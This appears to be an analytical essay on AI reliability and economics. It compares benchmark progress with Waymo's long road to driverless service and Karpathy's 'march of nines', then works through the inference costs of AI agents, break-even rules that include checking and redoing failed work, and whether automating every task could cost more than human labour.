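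A model's benchmark score can depend as much on the software around the model as on the questions. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must work out how they operate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, the same model scored 99.9 percent, and the run cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). The last third of the score therefore depended on keeping the model's earlier thinking available. This fits the idea that many remaining tasks share an obstacle, in this case memory, though the same change might help less in an office, where much of the context has never been written down.

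### Forty years of self-driving cars

We can learn more from driving than from any benchmark about how the last fifth goes in real work, because many people are paid to drive and nobody selects the situations they meet on the road.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1986 | A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drives itself on roads |
| About 2014 | Google's project, now called Waymo, gives a faultless demonstration ride around Palo Alto |
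| October 2020 | Waymo opens paid driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
| Early 2023 | Waymo passes one million miles with no human driver |
| May 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week |
| April 2025 | 250,000 paid rides a week |
| March 2026 | 500,000 paid rides a week |
| June 2026 | 271 million driverless miles in total |
| November 2026 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |

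The passenger in 2014 was Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that after that ride he thought the technology was very close. The public could first take a driverless ride six years later, in one small area.

Ridership grew quickly once the cars were good enough. Oh reports that weekly paid rides rose tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026. Growth may have slowed since. Waymo had aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in November it still reported "over half a million". FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates the number at between 550,000 and 700,000, from a fleet of about 4,500 cars in 15 cities.

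On ordinary streets, Waymo's cars have a better safety record than human drivers. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, about three where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo did these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file and that outsiders can download. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

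The same cars keep failing in situations that most people handle without much thought. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 of them because some passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists problems with flooded streets, a power cut and the traffic after a fireworks display. Construction zones have been the most persistent problem. Waymo began driving on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars entered closed lanes, and resumed in July after changing the software. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California barred the cars from freeways within a week, and Waymo suspended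 its freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

The problem with school buses was similar. Waymo released a software fix in late 2025, but most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened afterward, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It would be hard to list in advance situations like the one that led to a later recall. A car correctly followed a police officer's hand signals until something blocked its view of the officer, and then it had a collision.

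Waymo's cars have an excellent average injury rate even though they have trouble with road works. The rate averages over all the driving they do, most of which is routine, so a situation that comes up once in many thousands of miles hardly affects it. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. In the terms used for office work, the cars have a very high success rate on the tasks they cover, and freeway driving is again a remaining task.

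### The march of nines

Karpathy attributes the slow finish to a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he says. He thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months, and says there are more to go.

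This is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, and he offers no measurements for it. He isn't sure whether Tesla managed two nines or three. But the rule is close to what several forecasters assume, because near 100 percent reliability each nine adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, so the same work per nine means steady progress in log-odds.

On ARC-AGI-2, failures fell from 97 to 15.4 percent in nine months, a pace that would cut them tenfold in 11 months. They then fell to 5 percent in seven months, a pace that would cut them tenfold in 14 months. By this rough measure, progress hardly slowed, much as Karpathy would predict. The log-odds showed a bigger slowdown because they also count the rise in scores from almost zero to 50 percent as a large gain, though failures fall by less than half during that rise. On the corrected FrontierMath set, the pace would cut failures tenfold in about four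 months.

### How far other work resembles driving

Karpathy expects the march of nines to apply wherever mistakes can do a lot of harm, including in serious software such as a large company's systems, where a bug can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. He adds that software engineering is in some ways harder than self-driving, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do.

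AI systems also share a weakness with robotaxis that human workers don't have. Every Waymo car runs much the same software, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them. When the company issued its two recalls in November, they covered all 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports. If a language model misreads a certain kind of contract, it will do so in every law firm that uses it. (A fix can reach all of them just as quickly, when there is one.)

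Patel raised several objections to the comparison. He argued that much of the decade was spent teaching cars to see and to cope with unfamiliar scenes, while language models already have much general knowledge. Using one in a new field might then be more like taking a finished car to a new city. Karpathy was not convinced that models get so much of this without further work. He agreed with Patel that another copy of a model needs no new vehicle, and said that anything digital is far easier to change than anything physical.

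Regulation separates driving from most office work too. A state can order robotaxis off the freeway, but no agency has to approve a model before an employer uses it to draft invoices. Office errors are also easier to catch or undo. A firm can hold a draft until someone reads it, and programmers can restore yesterday's version of a program, but a car has to act at once and can't take back a turn into a closed lane. Medicine and some kinds of engineering are closer to driving in both respects, so their last tasks could take longer to automate for reasons unrelated to how capable the models are.

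Self-driving cars may also be less finished than they look. Karpathy points out that remote staff help the cars, so companies have partly moved the human worker out of sight. He says he doesn't know how Waymo's system works or how often people step in.

### How many nines a job needs

The benchmarks and the cars differ most in where people place the finishing line. A benchmark is more or less finished at 95 percent, but a taxi that completed only 95 percent of its trips safely would be dangerous. Waymo's cars drive 99.9999 percent of their miles without an injury crash, which is six nines, and human drivers manage more than five nines. The next table applies the measured paces to two finishing lines, assuming that the share of failures keeps shrinking at the same rate.

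| Pace | Time per nine | 80 to 99 percent | 80 to 99.9999 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, June to September 2026 | 4 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-2, February to September 2026 | 14 months | 19 months | 6 years |
| Karpathy's estimate for Tesla | 20 to 30 months | 2 to 3 years | 9 to 13 years |

The reliability a job requires matters about as much as the pace of improvement. At Tesla's pace, a job that needs only 99 percent would be ready in two or three years, while at the ARC-AGI-2 pace, a job that needs six nines (99.9999 percent) would take six years. The number of nines also depends on the unit. Six nines per mile is only five per ten-mile trip, so the driving figure doesn't apply directly to invoices or contracts.

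Most office work probably needs reliability nearer 99 percent than 99.9999 percent, because people in offices often make mistakes and other people catch them. The long history of self-driving cars is therefore a poor guide to how long office work will take, and a better one for surgery or running a power grid. But the two faster paces come from tests with a fixed list of questions. Waymo has known about its trouble with construction zones since at least the spring of 2026. It has changed its software and recalled its cars over the problem, and was still working on the remedy in late November.

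## What an AI system costs for an hour of human work

An agent often becomes more reliable if it works for longer or tries again, but both cost money. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a task is therefore incomplete without a price. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) estimates that running an agent on work that takes a software engineer an hour cost between 40 cents and $350, depending on the model and on how close the task was to the limit of what the model could do.

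### Where the bill comes from

AI companies charge for tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads (input) or writes (output). *Artificial Effort* (2026) gives the usual calculation for one run, which one then adds up over all the runs:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which compares agents that work with data, lists October 2026 prices of $0.06 to $10 per million input tokens and $0.40 to $50 per million output tokens. Output tokens include the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which can be much longer than the answer.

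Agents are expensive partly because they read the same text many times. At each step, the software normally sends the model the whole record of the task so far, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens read. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads about 10 million tokens over 100 steps and about 40 million over 200. Quartz (2026) cites a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which programming agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as chat.

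Companies give a large discount on cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier call. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol's prices per million tokens as $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. The next table applies those rates to a hypothetical run of five million tokens, leaving out a small charge for caching text.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
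|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 300,000 | $2.00 | $0.60 |
| Cached input | 4,500,000 | $0.20 | $0.90 |
| Output | 200,000 | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Whole run | 5,000,000 | | $3.50 |

Without the discount, the run would cost $11.60. The proportions are realistic. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up about 90 percent of tokens in programming runs with little reasoning. Output made up less than 4 percent of tokens but more than half the cost.

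The choice of model can affect the cost more than any of this. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, a basic agent cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the 5.5 cents it cost with GLM. Having several agents share the work multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

Failed attempts cost money too. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) describes cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At a 50 percent success rate, the $3.50 run costs $7 per success. This assumes that attempts are independent and that recognising a success costs nothing.

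Hourly cost is the inference cost of a task divided by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. If the $3.50 run does a job that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $1.75, even if the agent finishes in five minutes. Ord measures hourly cost on tasks at a model's 50 percent time horizon and does not adjust for failures.

### Ord's analysis of METR's cost chart

Ord asked whether the cost of using AI agents was rising as fast as the time horizons METR measured. He notes that over about seven years, models had grown 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, though efficiency had also improved greatly. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the cost per hour of human work stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the newest agents become less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks.

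METR couldn't answer Ord's question with its total spending, because it runs each model until more spending stops helping, and often well past that point. The total may therefore be many times what the model needed. Ord instead used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results, which plots time horizon against cost for several models and for people. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight diagonal line. For each model, he found the cheapest of these lines that touches the model's curve. He calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. Beyond it, extra spending still lengthens the tasks a model can do, but each extra dollar adds less.

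Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour on this chart, and hiring them for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The models cost far more near their limits. Grok 4's cost reached $13 an hour by the time its curve flattened, and the OpenAI models' costs rose close to or above the human rate.

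| Model | Length of task | Hourly cost | Cost of the task | Engineer's cost for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 | $90 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | $180 |

Of the two GPT-5 entries, the longer task is 2.7 times as long as the shorter one and costs about 25 times as much. On a two-hour task, GPT-5 costs as much as the engineer and fails half the time.

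Ord then compared the models and found that those that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at what he calls their saturation points, where spending 10 percent more lengthens the time horizon by only 1 percent. He considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

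Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the data. METR had apparently estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, an older model, so o3 and GPT-5 may have been several times cheaper. Some curves jump at the end because the models didn't submit an answer until the last moment. The chart covers only a few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line. He later described the result in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* as only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

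The evidence that cost rises as a single model nears its limit is stronger than the evidence that it rises from one model to the next. If GPT-5's tokens cost a third of the price assumed, its hourly cost would rise from about $4 to $40 as it neared its limit, instead of from $13 to $120, but the increase would still be about ninefold. The same error would distort a comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4, because it would change only GPT-5's cost.

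A more serious problem is that METR's chart relates a model's horizon to the most it could spend on a task, and many tasks end long before the model has spent the full $240. A larger budget may raise the measured horizon mainly by letting the model finish a few tasks much longer than two hours. In that case, dividing $240 by two hours overstates the cost of a typical two-hour task, possibly by a large factor.

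Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that rising inference bills don't necessarily bring AI labour closer to becoming uncompetitive. Bills can rise because models do bigger jobs, which also cost more when people do them, or because models use more computation relative to the human cost of the same job. If an agent's bill doubles when the task doubles in length, its cost per hour of human work hasn't changed. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the computation behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper's graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence of which kind of growth was more common.

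### What newer agents cost

In July 2026, METR (2026) measured costs for newer models on one problem by having agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agents started from a March record of 85.56 seconds. METR interviewed two experienced contributors and estimated that a 1 percent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

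In six runs, the budget at which people began to achieve more than agents for the same money ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no gains when it retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements and, at small budgets, were better value than people. An employer with $3,000 or less might choose one of these agents, but one with $30,000 would get more by hiring people for most of the work.

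This fits Ord's curves, in which agents start cheap and then gain less from each extra dollar. But $3,000 pays for 20 hours of human work, and the models Ord studied reached their limits at about two hours. METR's comparison covers a single optimisation problem and is rough, because the human cost comes partly from memory. Running experiments on graphics processors made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so free inference would have cut the cost of those runs by less than a third. METR thinks better software around the agents could make this spending less wasteful, but doubts the agents would then get much further.

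### How quickly the price of a given ability falls

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's case about new abilities. Training by trial and error often improves models by teaching them to produce longer outputs, so the first model that can do a difficult task may need an expensive run to do it. But Ord compared only models that were among the best when they came out, so the comparison doesn't show how the price of a task changes after the first model can do it.

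That price falls as developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, later models reach the same answer in fewer tokens, and chips and the software that runs models on them improve. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

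Epoch AI estimates that the overall cost of using AI for a given task falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. One task that AI failed in Epoch's trial was rebuilding the web page for a complex economic model. Suppose the first AI that can do this costs $50,000 to run. If costs fall tenfold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold, it would cost $2,000 after two years. The fall may not last, because models below a certain size may never make good general agents. Small models trained to imitate large ones also seem more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

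Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI earlier reported that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap* cites Epoch AI's median of 50 times a year, and 200 times for the period after January 2024. These figures track the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. Epoch AI now warns that they are poor evidence on this question, because they don't account for the longer outputs of reasoning models and are probably vulnerable to distortion by models trained with the benchmark in mind.

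*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the tokens the model used on the benchmark by the lowest available price per token. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year on graduate-level science questions and 12 on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified the factor was 4.7, but with only 13 data points, the 90 percent interval runs from a cost increase to a 32-fold fall.

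Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small gain in the score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. About half of the measured progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending. The share was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

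*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate of the fall in price, using 21,024 list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu estimates how price depends on capability among all the models on sale, and then how the price of a fixed level of capability changes from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 percent a year per token, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The average list price rose slightly, but buyers got more for their money because better models replaced older ones at similar prices, mostly during a few months of 2025. The price of a fixed level of capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

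Zhu finds that the data don't establish whether the cost of a completed task has fallen. The token counts all come from one round of measurement in the summer of 2026, so they can't show whether a model now needs fewer tokens than it did a year earlier. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, a rate that Epoch AI repeated in September 2026. Zhu's series can't test that estimate because it includes only 14 of the 87 models in the most relevant part of Emberson and Roodman's data.

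### How costs can rise and fall at once

An invented example shows how most of these findings fit together. In the first year, the best model costs $10 per million tokens and uses a million tokens on a routine task. A year later, a small model can do the same task with half a million tokens at $2 per million. The new best model still costs $10 per million tokens, but it can also do a harder task that takes five million tokens.

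| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's price per million tokens | $10 | $10 | None |
| Cheapest price per million tokens for the first year's ability | $10 | $2 | 5 times cheaper |
| Cost of the routine task | $10 | $1 | 10 times cheaper |
| Cost of the hardest task AI can do | $10 | $50 | 5 times more expensive |

The best model's list price has not changed, but the cost of using the newest ability has risen fivefold. Automating the same routine task now costs a tenth of what it did.

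The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token rises. In the FrontierMath example, the newer model's tokens were about three times as expensive, but the bill fell because it needed far fewer of them. This may explain part of the gap between the 40 percent yearly fall in Zhu's per-token prices and the much faster falls in cost per task. The studies also cover different periods and models, so some real disagreement probably remains. Even the cheapest models in the more capable half of Zhu's sample became only about 37 percent cheaper per token each year.

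If AI can do a task only at ten times the human cost, the expected wait for it to match that cost depends heavily on the estimate of how fast prices fall. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it reaches the human level after 11 months. A 5-fold yearly fall takes 17 months, and a 40 percent yearly fall takes about four and a half years. A shortage of chips could lengthen the wait. Epoch AI expects a shortage would raise the price of access to the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, though those would keep improving.

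### Checking the work and redoing failures

Even a very cheap agent can be poor value if somebody has to read everything it produces. Checking cost is the cost of the human work needed to verify or repair an AI system's output, and firms are unlikely to avoid it soon. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met its standard for employees.

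Suppose an agent attempts a task, a person checks the result, and the person does the task from scratch if the agent has failed. Let R be the running cost, C the checking cost, p the agent's success rate and H the cost of having a person do the task. The firm always pays R and C. With probability 1 − p, it also pays H. The average cost is

R + C + (1 − p)H

Using the agent is cheaper if this is less than H. Subtracting (1 − p)H from both sides gives the break-even rule:

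R + C < pH

For an agent to save money, its running cost and the cost of checking its work must together be less than its success rate times the human cost. If an engineer's work on a two-hour task costs $240 and the agent succeeds half the time, that limit is $120. Checking takes the engineer 15 minutes, which costs $30. The table compares a running cost of $10 with one of $240, which Ord's hourly rate implies for GPT-5 on a task of this length.

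| | Running cost $10 | Running cost $240 |
|---|---|---|
| Running and checking | $40 | $270 |
| Redoing failures, on average | $120 | $120 |
| Total | $160 | $390 |
| Compared with the engineer alone | $80 cheaper | $150 more expensive |

The cheap agent saves a third of the cost even though it fails half the time. The expensive one would lose money even if it never failed, because it costs as much as the engineer and its work still has to be checked. The firm can afford at most $90 per run, or $45 for each hour of human work.

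Price cuts soon stop helping much. If the $240 run becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls from $390 to $174. Another tenfold cut brings it to about $152, and even with a free agent it would be $150. That $150 pays for checking the work and redoing failures, so further savings have to come from a higher success rate or faster checks. An agent that costs $10 and succeeds 80 percent of the time would bring the total down to $88.

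Spending more on each run can save money. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents given the original description of one programming problem succeeded 47 percent of the time with little reasoning and 99 percent with more. For a task that a person would be paid $240 to do, that improvement is worth about $125. Rewriting the description in a more structured form raised success just as much, so some of the cheapest gains may come from stating the task clearly.

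The rule also limits how long a check can take. If the person checking the work would otherwise do it themselves, checking must take less than p times as long as doing the task. With a 50 percent success rate on a two-hour task, a one-hour check removes the whole saving, even if the agent is free. This is a problem for work such as research or contracts, where finding a subtle mistake can take nearly as long as writing the document.

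A second attempt helps only if the agent's failures are partly bad luck. In the $10 example, each further attempt costs $40 including its check, so it is worth making if it has more than a one-in-six chance of saving the $240. If attempts are independent, trying twice before giving the task to the engineer lowers the total from $160 to $120. If the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, the second attempt raises the total to $180. When METR ran agents repeatedly on the same task, the runs usually either all passed or all failed, which suggests that many tasks are closer to the second case.

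Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, argues that price cuts alone can do little to lengthen the tasks worth automating. If the risk of failure is constant, as in the half-life model, the agent's cost per success rises exponentially with task length, while the human's cost rises linearly. Suppose an agent costs $5 to run for each hour of human work, an engineer costs $120, and a computer can check results for free. The firm can afford 24 attempts per success, which allows tasks up to about 4.6 times the agent's 50 percent horizon. Halving the price raises this limit only to 5.6 times the horizon, whereas doubling the horizon doubles the maximum task length. The conclusion is a little too strong if prices keep falling tenfold every year or so, because each such fall adds 3.3 horizons to the limit. The limit is much lower if a person has to check the attempts.

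The break-even rule assumes that checks find every failure. Suppose the check in the $10 example misses one failure in ten. The firm then redoes fewer tasks, so the average cost appears to fall from $160 to $148, but one result in twenty is bad and goes undetected. Compared with an engineer who never makes such a mistake, the agent loses its advantage once a missed failure does more than $1,840 of damage. That risk could be reasonable for an internal report but unacceptable for a payment system. A failed attempt may also contain useful work, which would lower the cost of using the agent. If repairing the attempt costs half as much as starting again, the average cost falls from $160 to $100.

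The most a firm can pay for a run also depends on the wages of the person the agent replaces. For work that pays $30 an hour, a two-hour task costs $60 and a 15-minute check costs $7.50. With the same 50 percent success rate, the firm can pay at most $22.50 for a run, a quarter of the limit for the engineer's task. A run that costs $50 would save $40 on the engineer's task but lose $27.50 on the lower-paid one.

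## Whether full coverage could cost more than human labour

LEAP's definition of AGI lets a system cost up to five times as much as human labour. Some people expect the last tasks in general to be this expensive, so that AI able to do everything would cost more than the people it replaced. The argument has four premises:

1. The tasks that are hardest for AI need the most computation.
2. The computation that newly possible tasks need grows faster than its price falls.
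3. Setting up AI for a rare task has a fixed cost that a few uses can't repay.
4. The wages of the people who do these tasks stay about the same.

Even if all four are true, the answer depends on which costs are compared. Suppose AI does the office manager's eight routine tasks for $20 a week, but costs ten times what a person would be paid to settle disputes and negotiate.

| Who does the work | Cost per week |
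|---|---|
| A person does everything | $2,000 |
| AI does everything | $14,020 |
| AI does the routine tasks and a person does the rest | $1,420 |

AI that does the whole job costs seven times as much as the manager, but the firm can use AI for the routine work and keep paying a person for the rest, which costs less than having either one do everything. The firm will hand over negotiation only when AI does it for less than a person does, regardless of the average cost over all ten tasks.

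Hard tasks tend to need more computation when AI first manages them, as the cost figures from Ord and from Gundlach and colleagues suggest. But extra computation doesn't help when an agent only lacks context, and the task may be cheap once the agent has it. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of arguments about AI and economic growth, says that a lack of resources makes automation slow only if the last tasks need far more computation and data than the early ones.

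### What the company bills show

Several reports from spring 2026 seemed to show that AI already costs more than people. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, who said his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the AI budget he thought he would need was "blown away already". Tech Brew's *AI is so expensive that humans look cheap again* reports that Goldman Sachs found companies exceeding their first inference budgets "by orders of magnitude", and some software firms spending about 10 percent as much on AI as on engineering labour.

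None of these figures compares the cost of AI with the cost of a person completing the same task. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so much of its computing probably goes on training models and running experiments, which nobody could do by hand. The team spends more on computing than on its staff, but this doesn't show that people could do the same work for less.

Uber exhausted its budget for AI coding tools, which shows that its programmers used them more than the company had planned. Whether the tools were poor value also depends on how much more the programmers produced.

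By the Goldman Sachs figure, AI still cost those firms far less than their engineers did. If a firm's AI bill is a tenth of its engineering payroll, its cost per piece of software falls as long as the engineers produce over 10 percent more. If the bill grows to match the payroll, which could happen soon according to Tech Brew, the engineers have to produce more than twice as much for that cost to fall.

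Some of the spending may have achieved very little. Tech Brew describes internal leaderboards at Meta on which employees competed to use the most tokens. Fortune calculated that the top user could have spent more than $1 million in a month.

A company's total bill can also rise if AI's low price leads it to give agents much more work than it ever gave people.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks per month | 1,000 | 20,000 |
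| Cost per finished task | $240 | $16 |
| Total | $240,000 | $320,000 |

The AI bill is a third higher than the old payroll, although each task costs a fifteenth as much, because the firm now does 19,000 more tasks. Those extra tasks may or may not be worth doing. If a firm replaced every employee, its ratio of AI spending to payroll would be infinite, but its total costs could still be lower than before. The ratio therefore can't be used to judge whether AI is cheaper than employees. The head of the start-up Swan AI boasted about the size of his Anthropic bill because he wants to expand the company without hiring.

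### How long a new ability stays too expensive

Suppose AI can first do a task at R times the human cost, and the price of doing that task then falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it costs R/fᵗ times as much as a person. Setting this equal to 1 gives the delay before AI matches the human cost:

t = ln(R) / ln(f)

| Yearly fall in price | Delay from 10 times human cost | Delay from 100 times human cost |
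|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 5-fold | 17 months | 34 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the starting price, so even a very high starting price causes only a moderate delay if prices fall quickly. If prices fall fivefold each year, a ten-year delay would require a starting price almost ten million times the human cost, or about $2.3 billion for work that an engineer does for $240.

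The rate of decline matters much more, and estimates of it differ. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given task falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, while the 40 percent row uses Zhu's estimate for the price per token. Rogelberg reports that the analyst firm Gartner expects running a trillion-parameter model to become more than 90 percent cheaper over four years. A fall of exactly 90 percent would be a factor of about 1.8 a year, so a task that cost ten times as much as human labour would reach parity in four years. But Gartner's forecast is for a model of fixed size, and much of the saving on a given task comes from smaller models that learn to do it.

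The premise that computing needs grow faster than prices fall has some support. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even after price cuts. But it doesn't follow that full coverage would cost more than human labour, because each task keeps getting cheaper after AI first learns it. If the starting price of newly possible tasks were now ten times the human cost and tripled every year, while the price of any given task fell tenfold a year, each task would still eventually become cheaper than human labour.

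| AI can first do the task | Starting price, compared with a person | AI matches the human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 times | In 1 year |
| In 2 years | 90 times | In 4 years |
| In 4 years | 810 times | In 7 years |

Affordable coverage keeps growing, but at about two thirds of the pace of coverage at any price, or a bit less than half if starting prices rose 18-fold a year. The gap between what AI can do and what is worth paying for would widen, so AI could be able to do everything years before employers find it worth using for everything. This may exaggerate the problem, because harder tasks often take people longer too, which raises the cost of human labour.

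The formula covers only the cost of running the AI. Under the break-even rule, the combined cost of running the AI and checking its work must be less than the success rate times the human cost. If checking a $240 task costs $30 and the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, the firm can pay at most $162 per run. If the cost of a run starts at $2,400 and falls fivefold each year, it then takes 20 months to become affordable, instead of 17. If checking costs $110 and the agent succeeds half the time, the limit is $10 and the wait is almost three and a half years.

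### Set-up costs and rare tasks

Before an agent can do a task, somebody may have to connect it to the firm's systems, write instructions and test the results. Such fixed costs can keep people in jobs that machines could do. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines this effect in computer vision, at a time before general models could do much of the work. The researchers identified 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products for damage, and asked workers how accurate a system would have to be. They then compared the cost of building and running each system for five years with the wages it would save.

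Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. They estimate that a typical system costs $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain, so maintenance alone would cost 17 times what the bakery saved. Over five years, at their discount rate of 5 percent, engineering and maintenance would cost about $2.9 million, and the bakery would save about $13,000 in salary per baker. It would need about 220 bakers to break even, before paying for data or computing.

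They call this break-even size the minimum viable scale. Few firms reach it, so who builds the system matters enormously.

| How the system is built and used | Share of pay for visual tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own | 23 percent |
| Each firm builds its own, with free data and computing and a small engineering team | 49 percent |
| One system serves the whole US economy | 88 percent |

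Rogelberg cites the 23 percent figure to support Catanzaro's remark. But that figure is a share of the pay for visual tasks, which made up only 1.6 percent of US business pay, and it reflects the cost of building custom systems a few years ago, so it is not evidence about the price of a language model.

The vision study also shows why the last gains in accuracy can be so expensive. In the cost formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as much training data. The formula is least certain at high accuracy, and around 40 percent of the tasks needed more than 95 percent accuracy, which is beyond the range of the data it is based on.

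*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a model in which firms choose how much accuracy to buy. Many firms automate only part of the work, using AI for what it can do cheaply and leaving the doubtful cases to people. Firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for about 11 percent of the pay for visual tasks. Li and colleagues think partial automation will often remain cheapest in the long run, including for language models.

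That is harder to accept for language models. A firm that uses one doesn't pay for all of its training, and it can switch to a more accurate model when one comes out. Li and colleagues themselves find that far more tasks become worth automating when many firms share a system. General models also did well on GDPval without special training for each occupation, although Svanberg and colleagues had expected the need for specialised data to limit them. That limit still applies when the data is private, as with a manufacturer's catalogue of parts.

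Fixed costs remain a problem for rare tasks. In the earlier example, a $10 agent saved $80 on each two-hour job. If setting it up costs $8,000, the job has to come up 100 times before the firm saves anything, which takes 50 years if it comes up twice a year. People could keep doing many such tasks even if AI could do all of them. An agent that learned on the job, as a new employee does, would need much less setup, so that ability could make rare tasks affordable to automate as well as expanding the range of tasks AI can do.

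### Why long tasks become expensive

In Stakenborg's model, running an agent can cost more than a person's wages even when each step is cheap. In his main example, an agent makes 80 model calls at 22 cents each for every hour of human work, which comes to $17.60, compared with $150 for a person. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. It starts again after each failure until it succeeds, and checking its work is assumed to be free.

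If the risk of failure is constant, the expected number of attempts doubles with every five hours of task length. A 40-hour task takes 256 attempts and costs about $180,000, compared with $6,000 for a person. After Ord told him about Hamilton's analysis, Stakenborg corrected the model so that the risk falls as a task goes on. The 40-hour task then costs about $14,000, and agents become more expensive than people at a little over 24 hours instead of about 16.

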